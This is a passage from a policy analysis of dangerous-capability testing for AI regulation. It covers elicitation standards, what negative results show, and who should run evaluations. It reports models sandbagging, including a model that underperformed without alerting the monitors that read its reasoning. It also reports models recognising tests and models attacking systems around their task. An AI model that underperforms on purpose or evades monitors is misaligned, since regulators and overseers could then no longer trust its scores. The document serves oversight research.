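| Minimum set-up | Appropriate tools; every prompting technique that could help | Basic further training, command line, reasoning, handling of long tasks | Realistic prompts and tools; test-only model with fewer refusals | State-of-the-art elicitation; at least the tools expected in use |
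| Time | Pilot study before the main experiment | Hopefully under a month for a small, experienced team | A few days to a couple of weeks near a threshold | At least 20 business days for most risks and methods |
| When to stop | When useful prompting techniques run out | When no easy fixes remain and the main failures have had attention | When effort matches what a relevant attacker would achieve | No explicit rule |
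| Baselines | Chosen for each experiment | A reference model, such as GPT-4 | Known reference points, including human performance | Human scores, where applicable |
| Uncertainty | A specified type of analysis | Safety margin; checks for erratic scores | Error margins or confidence intervals, optional | Safety margin that allows for under-elicitation |
| Reporting | Shared format; negative results included | Reasons for each imperfect test run; signed declaration | Written analysis; advance registration optional | Elicitation method, results and random samples, sent to the AI Office |
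| Retesting | Elicitation also used to forecast later abilities | Ideally, another team tries to beat the score | Results may expire | On listed triggers; report update every six months for top models |

All four would reject Larch's first test, which used a plain prompt and a single attempt. They agree much less on how to decide when a better test is good enough, and a regulator would have to settle that question in a dispute.

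### What a legal standard would have to fix

The rest of the procedure depends largely on the attacker's skill and budget. Under the Code, a provider must match the elicitation skill of the misuse actors in its risk scenarios, but the provider writes those scenarios. A provider that imagines a teenager can stop testing much sooner than one that imagines a criminal gang. A law could avoid this by specifying the attacker, for instance a trained programmer with public tools and $1,000 to spend on each exercise. That budget covers 50 attempts at $20 each, or 500 if the price falls to $2, so a limit set in money rather than attempts adjusts automatically as prices change.

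The standard should also specify whether the attacker may use other models. The Frontier Model Forum warns that testing one model at a time can miss what several can do together, for example when one is good at ideas and another at carrying them out. A realistic test would include freely available models, since they are tools like any other. The score would partly reflect those models, so the tester would also have to run them without the new model to see what it adds.

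A standard procedure would need to set a minimum number of working days, a minimum computing budget and the qualifications of the test team. The Code's 20 business days is the most useful figure available, although the Code gives it as an example of what is appropriate, not as a firm minimum. The Code also entitles test teams to enough computing power for long runs and reruns, and to engineers who can find the bugs and refusals that lower a score. With only about ten days to test early versions of OpenAI's o1 in 2024, METR could not confidently set an upper limit on their capabilities, according to OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024). Small changes to the agent software were still producing substantial gains, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable.

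Reaching the minimum is not enough reason to stop, because the score may still be rising on day 20. METR's rule about failure types is sensible but depends on the tester's judgement. A simpler legal rule might require testers to continue until two successive rounds of improvement each add fewer than, say, two exercises out of 100. Testing could then end too early if the tester makes two weak attempts at improvement in a row, so this rule works best alongside METR's. Larch's first tester would have failed both rules by making no attempt at improvement and leaving an obvious fix untried.

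Baselines show whether the test set-up works. METR recommends running the same procedure on a familiar reference model. An unexpectedly low score for that model suggests a fault in the test, such as broken software. METR also suggests trying the procedure on a "password-locked" model, which is trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. If the procedure can't recover the hidden ability, testers have little reason to trust it on a model whose abilities they don't know.

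Human baselines give a score practical meaning, but they are uncertain. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that the model completes half the time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed those estimates to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. Including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error as large as the normal spread between individuals would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 8 hours might really be 3.5 or 18. The trend was much less sensitive, with the doubling time changing by less than 10% in every variation. Human baselines are therefore more reliable for showing how fast models improve than for deciding whether one model has crossed an eight-hour threshold.

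*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) fitted a more flexible curve to data from 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Getting from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is thus much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This is a further difficulty for a legal threshold on this scale, because a safety margin at the low end that looks large in human time could represent very little difference in capability.

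A regulator can use error bars to judge how much of a score might be luck. If Larch's 100 exercises are a random sample of possible ones, a score of 62 has a 95% range of roughly 52 to 72, which is above the threshold of 50. The first score, 30, has a range of 21 to 39. That range excludes 62 because it accounts only for luck in the choice of exercises, not for poor elicitation. Error bars are worth reporting, but a narrow range around a badly elicited score could easily give an official false confidence.

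The law also has to specify which end of the range determines a model's tier. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that METR put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. Under a hypothetical threshold of 24 hours, the model would be in the lower tier by its central estimate and in the upper tier by the top of its range. If missing a dangerous model is much worse than over-regulating a harmless one, the upper end is the better guide. Using it would also give developers a reason to pay for more precise tests.

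Testers should report the prompts, tools, budgets and failed runs as well as the score. Under the Code, the provider tells the AI Office how it elicited the model and supplies at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If a fixable fault spoiled one run in ten, there would be a 59% chance that none of five random samples showed it. The AI Office can ask for more samples, but it may not know that it needs to. METR's rule that the tester must explain every imperfect test run would catch far more of these faults, but it takes a lot of labour.

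Some developers also write down their method and scoring rules before testing, which makes it harder to adjust them later to get a convenient result. The Frontier Model Forum adds that this is sometimes undesirable, because testers often discover design flaws only once they start. A law could let testers change the plan if they record each change and the reason for it.

Under the Code, a provider must update its report when it has reasonable grounds to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds. Examples include new tools, more computing power when the model runs, further training and materially better test methods. The list is sensible, but the provider decides whether a change is "material". The top models on the market also need a new report every six months, unless their abilities and tendencies haven't changed, a more capable model will replace them within a month, or they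 count as no riskier than a model already judged safe. The Frontier Model Forum suggests treating results as valid for a limited time, because people often find better techniques soon after a release. A fixed expiry date would be easier to enforce, since nobody would have to agree that anything had changed.

### When models outgrow the test

Even thorough elicitation reveals little about the upper limit of a model's capabilities if the test has no tasks that are hard enough. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of its original time-horizon tasks took people eight hours or less. METR then enlarged the set, but its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledged that few of the tasks still defeated the latest models. The range around the Opus 4.6 estimate is enormous because a model that solves nearly everything leaves few failures from which to estimate its limits.

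In November, Kinniment and colleagues at METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. On the original tasks, the length of task that the best models could manage doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, if a test's longest tasks were four times as long as the best model could manage, models would catch up in about eight months.

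A saturated test can still show that a model is above a low threshold. If Larch's successor solves 98 of the 100 hacking exercises, it clearly passes the threshold of 50. But the test could not show whether the successor belongs in a new tier for far more dangerous models, or how it compares with another model that also solves 98. A legal standard should therefore include tasks well above the threshold and require a new test before the best models solve nearly all of them.

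Harder tasks are often harder to grade. METR's update also added work that needs judgement, Newsroom America reports. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results depend on expert opinion, which a provider can dispute far more easily than a computer's record that an attack succeeded. Repeated attempts also take a lot of staff time, because a person has to read every answer.

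### A fixed protocol or a performance standard?

A fixed protocol specifies the prompts, tools, number of attempts (50, for example) and budget, while a performance standard specifies how good the elicitation must be and leaves the method to the tester. The Code mostly uses performance standards.

Fixed protocols produce comparable scores, which matters for the AI Act because its upper tier depends on comparing a model with the most advanced ones. Fixed protocols are also easier to enforce, because an inspector can check that a provider made 50 attempts, whereas showing that its elicitation fell short of the state of the art takes experts and perhaps a long court case. They also help small developers predict what the test will cost.

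A fixed protocol goes out of date, and an outdated one can lower a model's score. A rule written in 2022 would reasonably have required worked examples in the prompt, which make R1 perform worse. A developer that knows the exact test can also train a model to fail it. METR recommends active elicitation partly because it makes this harder.

A performance standard covers new techniques without being amended, but "state-of-the-art" means little until someone applies it to a case. METR's declaration suggests a more precise version, in which the testers state that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically and that another team would be unlikely to do much better. Ideally, another team then tries to do better. A law could treat a test as inadequate if an independent team, with the same budget and the techniques publicly known at the time, raises the score by more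 than a set amount. If that amount were ten exercises, Larch's first test would fail by 22 exercises.

Limiting the second team to techniques known at the time protects a provider from blame for missing a method that nobody had invented. The model should still be reclassified if a new method shows that it belongs in a different class, because an attacker will use that method.

A fixed protocol and a performance standard work well together. A short fixed protocol would be the minimum for every model and would produce comparable scores. The performance standard would require testers to go beyond it whenever they could elicit more capability from the model. The law could specify the attacker to assume, the budget and the expiry date, and leave the prompts and tools to a technical annex.

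Someone would then have to keep the annex current. In *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) propose an EU taskforce for this kind of work, within the bodies that the AI Act created. They want evaluations to meet four standards: internal validity (the result is sound for the test itself), external validity (it holds outside the test), reproducibility, and portability (roughly, other institutions can readily use the evaluation). The Code adopted the first three as requirements, but the taskforce remains a proposal.

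Its main advantage over ordinary lawmaking would be speed. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter recommended regular reviews, perhaps every two years, with emergency updates. If time horizons keep doubling every four months, they will grow 64-fold between two such reviews, so a technical annex would need revising several times a year. Those revisions would require specialists, whom the AI Office already struggles to hire. The same experts called for the office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, with faster recruitment and higher pay. A taskforce would compete for the same small group of candidates.

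## What follows when a test finds no dangerous capability?

A test that finds no dangerous capability makes it less likely that the model has one, but how much less depends on how thorough the test was. Larch's first test used a plain prompt and allowed one attempt, so it would probably have produced a low score however good Larch was at hacking. A law that treats a capability as absent whenever a test fails to find it gives that test the same legal effect as a thorough one.

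### What sixty failures show

Suppose a tester gives Larch one difficult hacking exercise 60 times, and Larch fails every time. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of 60 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. That chance falls to 5% when

*p* = 1 − ⁶⁰√0.05 ≈ 4.9%,

so the 95% upper bound on Larch's success rate is about 5%. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives almost the same answer.

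A 5% success rate is still useful to an attacker, who would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. To show with the same confidence that this chance is no more than 5%, the tester would have to record about 2,900 failures in a row.

The bound also applies only to the set-up the tester used. If Larch had no command line during the tests, even 2,900 failures would be little evidence of what it could do with one.

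Ordinary error bars can hide this uncertainty. Testers often calculate them by repeatedly drawing random samples from the recorded attempts and measuring how much the score varies. When every attempt has failed, every sample contains only failures, so the error bar runs from 0% to 0%. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) warns that its error bars can be too narrow when the success rate is near zero and there are few attempts.

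### How likely is the capability after a clean test?

An upper bound on the success rate doesn't give the probability that the model has the capability. That probability also depends on how likely the capability was before the test (the prior) and on the share of capable models that the test detects.

With a prior of 20%, 200 of every 1,000 models like Larch would have a dangerous capability. The test detects 70% of those, or 140 models, and misses 60. It raises no false alarms, so the other 800 models all pass. Of the 860 negative results, 60 are wrong, so a model that tests negative has about a 7% chance (60 ÷ 860) of having the capability.

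A negative result that lowers the probability of a dangerous capability from 20% to 7% is useful. But if a false negative is twenty times as bad as a false positive, the regulator should still put the model in the upper tier, because 7% is above the threshold of 1/21 (about 4.8%). A negative result would justify the lower tier only if the test caught more than 80% of capable models.

A second test can help if it would miss different models from the first. If it also catches 70% of models with the capability, independently of the first test, it will miss 18 of the remaining 60, and the probability that a model has the capability after two negative results falls to 18 ÷ 818, or about 2%. If the second tester copies the first tester's prompt and tools, the second test will probably miss the same 60 models, and the probability will stay near 7%.

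The 70% is the hardest number to find because nobody has a list of commercial models with known hidden capabilities on which to try a test. Researchers can use password-locked models, which are trained to hide an ability, but these abilities may be easier to unlock than those hidden in commercial models.

### What "not found, therefore absent" assumes

For an existing model, a negative result rests on three assumptions Barnett and Thiergart name: that the testers have considered every threat, that a model that fails the proxy task could not do the real harm by some other route, and that the elicitation was adequate. They think developers might be able to justify all three for misuse by people, because testers can study what attackers know and can have better access than attackers do, for example to versions without safety training. The assumptions are much harder to justify for harm a model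 might do on its own. The model could find routes that no human had considered, and the testers would need to get close to the true limit of its abilities.

Companies also use tests of today's model to decide whether it is safe to train the next one. They look for precursor capabilities, meaning skills that should appear before the dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart find seven assumptions in that reasoning:

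- The testers have covered the threats that future models will pose.
- The proxy tasks are good measures of the precursors.
- A model really does need the precursors before it can gain the dangerous capability.
- The testers have fully elicited the precursors.
- The gap in training compute between precursor and danger is large enough for testers to notice the precursor in time.
- Someone is tracking everything that improves the models.
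- The resulting forecasts are accurate.

Since 2024, researchers have mostly tested the assumption that testers can elicit a model's full capabilities, and the results have been discouraging. Events have also cast doubt on the assumption that testers have considered every threat. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test with decoy targets to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the decoys in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. Sol had already been on the market for weeks when that figure was published.

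Testers should therefore report a negative result together with the conditions of the test. When US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the American and British government institutes, tested OpenAI's o1, they called their findings a partial assessment at one point in time. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proposes an audit that ends in a restricted claim about the model instead of a capability score. For Larch, such a claim might be "solved 30 of 100 exercises with a plain prompt and one attempt", which officials could not easily mistake for the limit of its ability.

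### Models that recognise tests or underperform on them

Sandbagging, whether by the model or arranged by its developer, casts doubt only on negative results. Once Larch has solved 62 exercises under sound conditions, we know it can, even if it scores lower elsewhere.

A model that can tell a test from ordinary use could behave differently in each. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could distinguish records of tests from records of real use. It measured success by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect sorting. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family.

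This ability has an elicitation gap too. Li and colleagues found that a model could score up to 0.08 lower on a fixed set of questions used for every model than on the questions that worked best for it.

Models also seem to recognise tests without being asked. *The Evaluation Differential* cites internal signs that a Claude model recognised it was being tested on about 26% of the problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, compared with under 1% of real conversations.

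A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they remarked on being tested. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which changing a model's awareness of a test also changed its safety-related behaviour, and the size and direction of the change varied between models. Most of this work concerns how safely models behave, so it is only indirect evidence about capability scores. Even so, at least one outside evaluator has declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends) because the model appeared to recognise the test.

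The clearest recent evidence on sandbagging comes from OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which reports that when testers pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade oversight, it underperformed on evaluations without alerting the monitors that read its written reasoning. Astra did this under instruction, and in OpenAI's other tests it broke security restrictions less often than its predecessor. The finding therefore shows that Astra can sandbag undetected, not that it tends to. Even so, a regulator can't take an innocent-looking record of the model's reasoning as proof that a low score is genuine.

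Six days after the release, OpenAI added a similar warning about its alignment tests to the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026): "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

### How well can testers recover a hidden capability?

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested whether sandbagging, in which a model does worse on a test than it could, can be detected. It used a contest between two teams from UK AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team prepared five models, two of which, Cedar and Oak, sandbagged on some tests. The other three did not, although two of them behaved in odd ways meant to arouse suspicion. A blue team of three or four people had to work out which models were sandbagging.

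After 160 person-hours, the blue team had correctly classified only one model, Oak, which it suspected of sandbagging. It rated every honest model more than 90% likely to be sandbagging. In this small sample, the only model it judged fit for deployment, Cedar, was sandbagging.

The researchers then gave the blue team 80 more hours and let it train the models. Training Cedar on one correct demonstration of a test question raised its scores sharply, and the team raised its estimated probability that Cedar was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. The team also cleared one honest model. It lost confidence in its correct suspicion of Oak, however, and had no time to train Oak on the hacking exercises where it was underperforming. By the end, the team had judged two of the five models correctly.

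In later analysis, training on a single correct demonstration restored full performance in every sandbagging model. The demonstration had to come from the same kind of task; training a model on other tasks, or only to stop it refusing, did not work. A tester checking whether Larch is hiding an ability to hack should therefore train it on a hacking exercise, and may miss the ability if they don't think to do so.

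This training was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it, because the scores of models that were not sandbagging sometimes rose too. That would matter to a court deciding whether a developer had cheated, but it matters less for choosing a tier, because the higher score counts whatever the reason for the lower one. One demonstration is also too little to teach a model the skill itself.

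The experiment doesn't provide a detection rate that a regulator could use, because Taylor and colleagues had only ten models, including those from a practice round, and one blue team. They also caution that models trained to underperform may be easier to unlock than models that underperform deliberately without such training.

Other checks are less reliable so far. In the same contest, probes of the models' internals for signs of deception correctly flagged one sandbagging model. But they also reacted to harmless behavior in models that weren't sandbagging, so the blue team didn't rely on them.

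*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tests a check that psychologists use to detect faked memory loss. A person who doesn't know the answers to 100 questions with four options each should get about 25 right by guessing. A score of 10 would happen by chance less than once in a thousand tests, so it suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. Small models told to underperform did not avoid the right answers like this, so the check could not detect their underperformance.

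Outside evaluators often lack the access to do better. METR wrote that the set-up for its April 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3 was "not robust to sandbagging by the model" and that METR had too little information to interpret the results fully. Uuk (2026) quotes this statement in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, a submission to the European Commission from the non-profit Future of Life Institute. Uuk adds that METR could not have detected deliberate underperformance without seeing the model's internal reasoning. METR repeated the caveat when it tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, and noted that other agent software might elicit much more capability from them.

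### What developers have done when in doubt

Anthropic's safety policy requires stronger safeguards if a model reaches a capability threshold, or if the company has not yet determined that the model is far enough below it. Under the second condition, the company must show that a model is clear of the threshold before it can release the model without the stronger safeguards. Anthropic applied this condition in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). The ASL-3 safeguards are meant to stop people from using the model to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and to prevent theft of its weights.

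Anthropic said it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed this protection, and that it might remove the safeguards if further tests showed they were unnecessary. But in internal tests, Opus 4 was better than earlier models at advising novices on producing biological weapons, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. The precaution required more than 100 security controls, and its filters sometimes block legitimate questions.

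OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025. It gave ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and run code, its "High" rating for biological and chemical capability. A model meets the threshold for that rating if it can meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the decision in *Risky Business* as an example for other developers. But ailabwatch noted in *ChatGPT Agent* that the model performed much like earlier ones such as o3, which OpenAI had not rated High. Either o3's rating was too low or ChatGPT agent's was higher than its test scores required. OpenAI also rated GPT-5's reasoning model High without definitive evidence that it met the threshold.

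OpenAI judged that GPT-5.2-Codex did not reach High capability in cybersecurity (*Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card*). On 5 February 2026, it released the next version, GPT-5.3-Codex, with High safeguards. OpenAI said it lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached High but could not rule it out. Altman was less careful in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), calling the model "our first model that hits 'high'". People can easily restate a precautionary rating as a claim about what the model can do.

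Six months later OpenAI had to consider its top rating, Critical, which covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule this out for Astra. It tightened security at once and paused any work on the model that did not yet meet the new rules. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of writing exploits, but it might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra again did much better than Sol and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then watched it break into a hardened browser and operating system, and OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating 25 days after its announcement.

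The move from High to Critical roughly tests Barnett and Thiergart's assumption about the gap between precursor and dangerous capabilities. OpenAI had enough time in six months to strengthen its safeguards with each release, but not to get everything ready for Astra, since it still had to pause some of the work.

In February 2026, Anthropic kept Claude Opus 4.6 at ASL-3, although its tests could no longer show that the model was below the next threshold. The model had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous research ability. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic based its conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, from which it argued that the model could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company.

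The test results also depended heavily on elicitation. According to the web summary *Claude Opus 4.6*, Opus 4.6 made code run 190 times as fast on one programming task with the standard agent software, and 427 times as fast with an experimental version. Anthropic equated a 300-fold gain with about 40 hours of expert work, so the model passed that mark only with the experimental software.

That month Anthropic wrote that its thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated" and that evaluation science could not yet provide conclusive answers. It said it had applied the relevant safeguards in such unclear cases. The Opus 4.6 decision is hard to reconcile with that practice, unless the survey counts as good enough evidence that the model was below the threshold. The answers of sixteen employees of the company that wanted to release the model are weak evidence of this, even if they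 were right.

Developers made all these choices under their own policies, which they can change. Anthropic said that its early move in 2025 had let it develop and refine its ASL-3 safeguards before it needed them. Developers can take precautions more easily when their safeguards are ready, but lawmakers can't assume that they will be.

### Has better testing ever reversed a clearance?

Cedar is the clearest documented case of a model being cleared while it was underperforming. The blue team cleared it, then trained it and discovered the underperformance. But researchers had built Cedar to underperform.

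There seems to be no public case in which a developer or regulator formally found that a commercial model lacked a dangerous capability and better elicitation later showed that the same model had it. GPT-5.3-Codex received a higher rating than GPT-5.2-Codex, but they are different models, so this does not show that the earlier rating was wrong. Astra went from "cannot rule out" to "yes", so the change did not overturn a negative finding.

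The absence of known cases in which a test wrongly cleared a model is weak evidence that such cases are rare. Outsiders seldom have the access to repeat a dangerous-capability test properly, and developers have little reason to retest an old model once they have released its successor, so wrong clearances could be fairly common without coming to light.

### Who should bear the doubt?

A law could presume that a model belongs in the lower tier until someone proves that it is dangerous. This presumption is cheap to administer, and it spares small developers, most of whose models are harmless, from having to prove it. But it also rewards developers for not testing their models for dangerous capabilities.

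Placing a model in the upper tier by default, until its developer rules out the capability, reverses that incentive, because the developer then needs a convincing test to get the model out. Barnett and Thiergart would go further for high-risk systems and let regulators stop development if a developer failed to justify the assumptions behind its tests. But ruling out a capability may be impossible with current methods, as Anthropic found when Opus 4.6 saturated its tests. If no developer can meet the standard, every model stays in the upper tier, and the tier no longer separates dangerous models from harmless ones.

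Which presumption is better depends on how likely the model was to have the capability before testing. The table keeps the earlier assumptions that the test catches 70% of capable models without false alarms, and that the upper tier is the right classification when the probability of capability exceeds 1/21. The last column shows how many models deliberately built with hidden capabilities a test would have to unlock, without a miss, to show with 95% confidence that its catch rate is high enough.

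| Prior | Probability after a negative result | Catch rate needed for the lower tier | Built models to unlock in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.6% | No test needed | None |
| 20% | 7% | Over 80% | 14 |
| 50% | 23% | Over 95% | 59 |

If a model has a prior of 2%, it is sensible to presume that it belongs in the lower tier, even without a test. Most models probably fall into this group, and a regulator could identify them roughly from their training compute, general test scores and resemblance to older models. If a model has a prior of 50%, only an excellent test could justify the lower tier, so the law should presume the upper one. Taylor and colleagues had four sandbagging models across both rounds of their contest, far fewer than the 14 or 59 that a regulator would want. A cost ratio below twenty would relax all these requirements.

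Between those cases, a provisional tier seems the best choice. The law would place the model in the upper tier for a fixed period, and then a stronger test would decide its classification. No AI law now in force appears to have such a rule for inconclusive tests, but OpenAI's treatment of Astra in August 2026 worked much like one. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that company safety policies have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU, so legislators could borrow this practice too. EU legislators could also appeal to the precautionary principle, which Uuk describes as firmly enshrined in EU law. It allows authorities to act against a serious risk before they have full proof.

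The law would have to say what happens if the date passes without an adequate test. The model should stay in the upper tier, since a developer could otherwise leave that tier by waiting. The developer would also need a right to a decision once it had supplied the test, so that an overworked regulator could not keep a harmless model in the upper tier by doing nothing.

The retest would have to use stronger elicitation than the original, including further training where the regulator suspects sandbagging. Another 60 failed attempts with the same set-up would lower the upper bound on the success rate from about 5% to 2.5%, but would not show how the model performs with a better set-up.

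While it is uncertain whether the model has a dangerous capability, the upper-tier duties to secure its weights and not release them should apply from the first day, because the developer can't recall stolen or published weights. The more expensive paperwork, such as a fuller risk report, could wait for the retest.

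## Who should run the tests?

The developer should usually run the first test, because it has the model, the computing power and the engineers who know the model's faults. But the developer benefits from a low score, so a low score should keep a model in the lower tier only after someone else has tried to get a higher one. This second tester could be a government institute, an external evaluator hired by the developer, or one appointed by the regulator.

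| | Developer | Government institute | Evaluator the developer chooses | Evaluator the regulator appoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Knows the model best; may lack specialists in weapons or disease | Strong on security threats; may know classified ones | Often strong in one field | Regulator can match the expert to the risk |
| Access | Complete | Whatever the developer agrees to | Whatever the contract allows | Whatever the law lets the regulator order |
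| Independence | None | No fee from the developer, but access depends on goodwill | Weak, as the developer picks, pays and admits | Strong, if rules cover past and future ties |
| Cost | Developer pays | Taxpayers pay | Developer usually pays, sometimes in free credits | Public budget, or a fee on developers |
| Speed | Fastest; can start during training | Fast where an agreement exists | Fast once both sides sign | Slow, unless a list of experts is ready |
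| Example | Anthropic on Claude Opus 4.6 | UK AISI | METR | Experts under the EU's AI Act |

Designing a test and running it can be separate jobs. Government specialists could write secret hacking exercises, for instance, and have a contractor run them. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, notes that the boundary between the two jobs is sometimes blurred.

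### The four arrangements in practice

Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 show a strength and a weakness of having developers test their own models. The company had experimental agent software that an outsider might never have had, and it more than doubled the model's speed-up on one programming task. But to decide whether the model could do a junior researcher's job, the company relied mainly on asking 16 of its own employees.

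UK AISI is a research unit inside a British government department. It has no legal power to demand a model, so it depends on agreements with developers, as CAISI does in the United States. Its work includes the joint test of OpenAI's o1 with its American counterpart and the hacking tests of March 2026. Because taxpayers fund it, it can publish a result that a developer dislikes, but the developer can respond by offering less access next time. A government that wants AI companies to invest in the country may also be reluctant to annoy them. The institutes share methods, which helps the smaller ones. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* describes a meeting in Seoul where their international network continued working out common practice.

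METR, a non-profit, is the best-known evaluator that developers invite in. It investigated how OpenAI's models came to break into Hugging Face in July 2026. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026), the inquiry used about $400,000 in credits for running OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free, and a model from the same family as those in the attack. This doesn't show that the findings were wrong, and few non-profits could have paid such a bill themselves, but METR depended on the company whose models it was investigating for most of its computing budget and one of its main tools.

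The EU has rules for experts whom the regulator appoints, but the Commission is not known to have appointed anyone under them yet.

Who chooses the evaluator matters even when every evaluator is honest. Suppose five evaluators would get scores of 30, 41, 48, 55 and 62 from Larch, the model from the hacking example, because some are better at elicitation than others. The threshold is 50. A developer that knows their reputations can hire the first and stay in the lower tier without pressuring anyone. If a regulator picked one evaluator at random, Larch would have a 40% chance of reaching the upper tier. If the regulator picked two and counted the higher score, the chance would be 70%, and with three it would be 90%. A regulator that knew which evaluator was best could appoint the fifth, and Larch would reach the upper tier. Appointment by a regulator therefore works much better if the regulator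 can recognise skill or pay for more than one attempt.

### When must an EU provider bring in outsiders?

The Code of Practice requires its signatories to have qualified, independent external evaluators test their systemic-risk models, in addition to the signatories' own tests. It allows two exceptions.

A provider may skip the external tests for a particular risk if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the full assessment. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the older one on relevant benchmarks that are quick to run. A provider that elicits capabilities poorly can therefore avoid the external tests that would expose the problem. If Larch's developer were a signatory with a model in the upper tier, it could run those benchmarks with a plain prompt, get a low score and conclude that external tests were unnecessary.

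The second exception applies if the provider can't find a qualified evaluator despite searching early, for example through a public call that stays open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is hard to avoid while evaluators are scarce, but the stricter the definition of a qualified evaluator, the more often a provider can truthfully report that it found none.

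The AI Office is working on that definition. In June 2026 it invited experts to a workshop on the standards that evaluators engaged by providers should meet. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) excluded the scientific panel and experts the Commission itself appoints, so those groups have separate rules. The AI Office selected 20 organisations, and experts from 19 of them attended online on 15 July.

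The AI Office presented a system for scoring evaluators on qualification and independence, and published its report on the workshop on 21 October. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* says evaluators should know the relevant field, such as biology or cybersecurity, have the skills to assess systemic risks, and be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. Participants were broadly positive but raised concerns, and suggested clearer criteria for scoring financial and management independence. The system is still a proposal, and the office describes the report as its current view, which may change. The stated aim is to communicate "(parts of)" the system, so some of the scoring may stay internal.

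Scores are better suited to measuring an evaluator's qualifications than its independence. Evaluators can be more or less experienced, and a regulator can reasonably accept slightly less experience in a new field. But if the two scores were added together, a highly skilled team that depended on the provider for most of its income could outscore a competent team with no ties to the provider. For example, the first team might get nine points for skill and three for independence, for a total of 12, while the second got five and six, for a total of 11. A separate minimum for each score would prevent this.

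### Experts whom the Commission appoints

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026, sets out the detailed rules. It allows the Commission to order a provider to grant access up to the level the provider's own employees have.

Article 3 covers independence. When the Commission assesses an expert, it must take into account:

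- shared ownership, governance, management, personnel or resources;
- any earlier appointment to evaluate models for the Commission;
- contracts with the provider concerned, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months.

The expert must stay independent throughout the appointment, keep the provider's information confidential and follow suitable security protocols. Each expert also makes a declaration of interest, modelled on the one in the rules for the scientific panel, the European Commission's *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025). Under those rules, panel members may not be employed by a provider or have a contract with one during their term if this could affect their independence. Article 3 is less strict, because it only lists factors for the Commission to consider. It also does not make clear whether earlier work for the Commission counts for or against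 an expert.

Article 4 lets the Commission choose who runs the tests in several ways. It can publish a call for expressions of interest, keep a standing list of those who qualify and pick from it without a further procedure. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly or use the EU's ordinary procurement procedures. Using the list or the panel is faster than an open call, which could take months while the model is already on sale.

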